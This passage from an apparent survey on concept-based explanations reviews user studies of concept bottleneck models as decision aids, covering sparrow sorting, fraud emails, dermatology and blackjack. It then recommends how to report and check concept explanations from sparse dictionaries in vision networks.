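All these tests measure whether people understand concepts, not whether the concepts help them do anything. The best evidence on whether concepts help comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict a few concepts chosen by people and base the final answer only on those. These concepts have reliable names from the start, so they should be an easier case than extracted concepts.

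*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants sorted pictures of birds into two species of sparrow. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw six concepts such as "striped chest", and some could correct the concepts and watch the answer change. The other experiment had the same design but used emails, some of them fraudulent.

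Concepts improved people's accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people used the option to change them. With emails, people were right 76 per cent of the time without help, 81 per cent with the model's answer alone and 83 per cent with concepts. The last two figures did not differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, people who saw concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

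*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 12 skin specialists diagnosing photographs and 104 other people playing blackjack. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. If explanations using concepts with known names can have this effect, the risk is greater with extracted concepts, whose names are guesses.

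### Giving and reading concept explanations

Anyone who publishes a concept explanation should report the layer, because a named concept's importance can change from one layer to the next. They should also report the dictionary's size and sparsity, how many seeds they tried, and in how many the concept reappeared. A useful report might read: "This concept comes from an SAE with 16,384 atoms in the last block of a DenseNet. It reappeared in four of five seeds. Deleting it lowers the score for basketball by 1.2, compared with 0.1 for a random concept of similar activity."

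The last figure is the baseline, and the 1.2 would be hard to judge without it. User studies need a baseline too. In an older type of test, participants choose which of two images activates a neuron, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In earlier research, participants were right 83 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for a ViT. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with example images that carried almost no information, and participants still scored 60 per cent for the ResNet and 54 per cent for the ViT, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Measured against these baselines, the ViT does better, with a gain of 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet.

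A name such as "wheel" applies to one concept in one dictionary. Before using it for a concept in another layer or network, researchers should check that both concepts are active on the same image regions, including in images outside each concept's top ten. If they plan to edit the network, they should also compare the effects of removing each concept. Images that separate likely cues, such as wheels without roads and roads without wheels, would help test whether the name is accurate.

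Recurrence doesn't prove that a network uses a concept, and a concept found in only one network may still be important. In the survey of 162 networks, model-specific dimensions contributed as much to each network's similarities between images as universal ones did. To find out whether a particular decision depends on a concept, researchers have to change that concept in that network and measure whether the decision changes.
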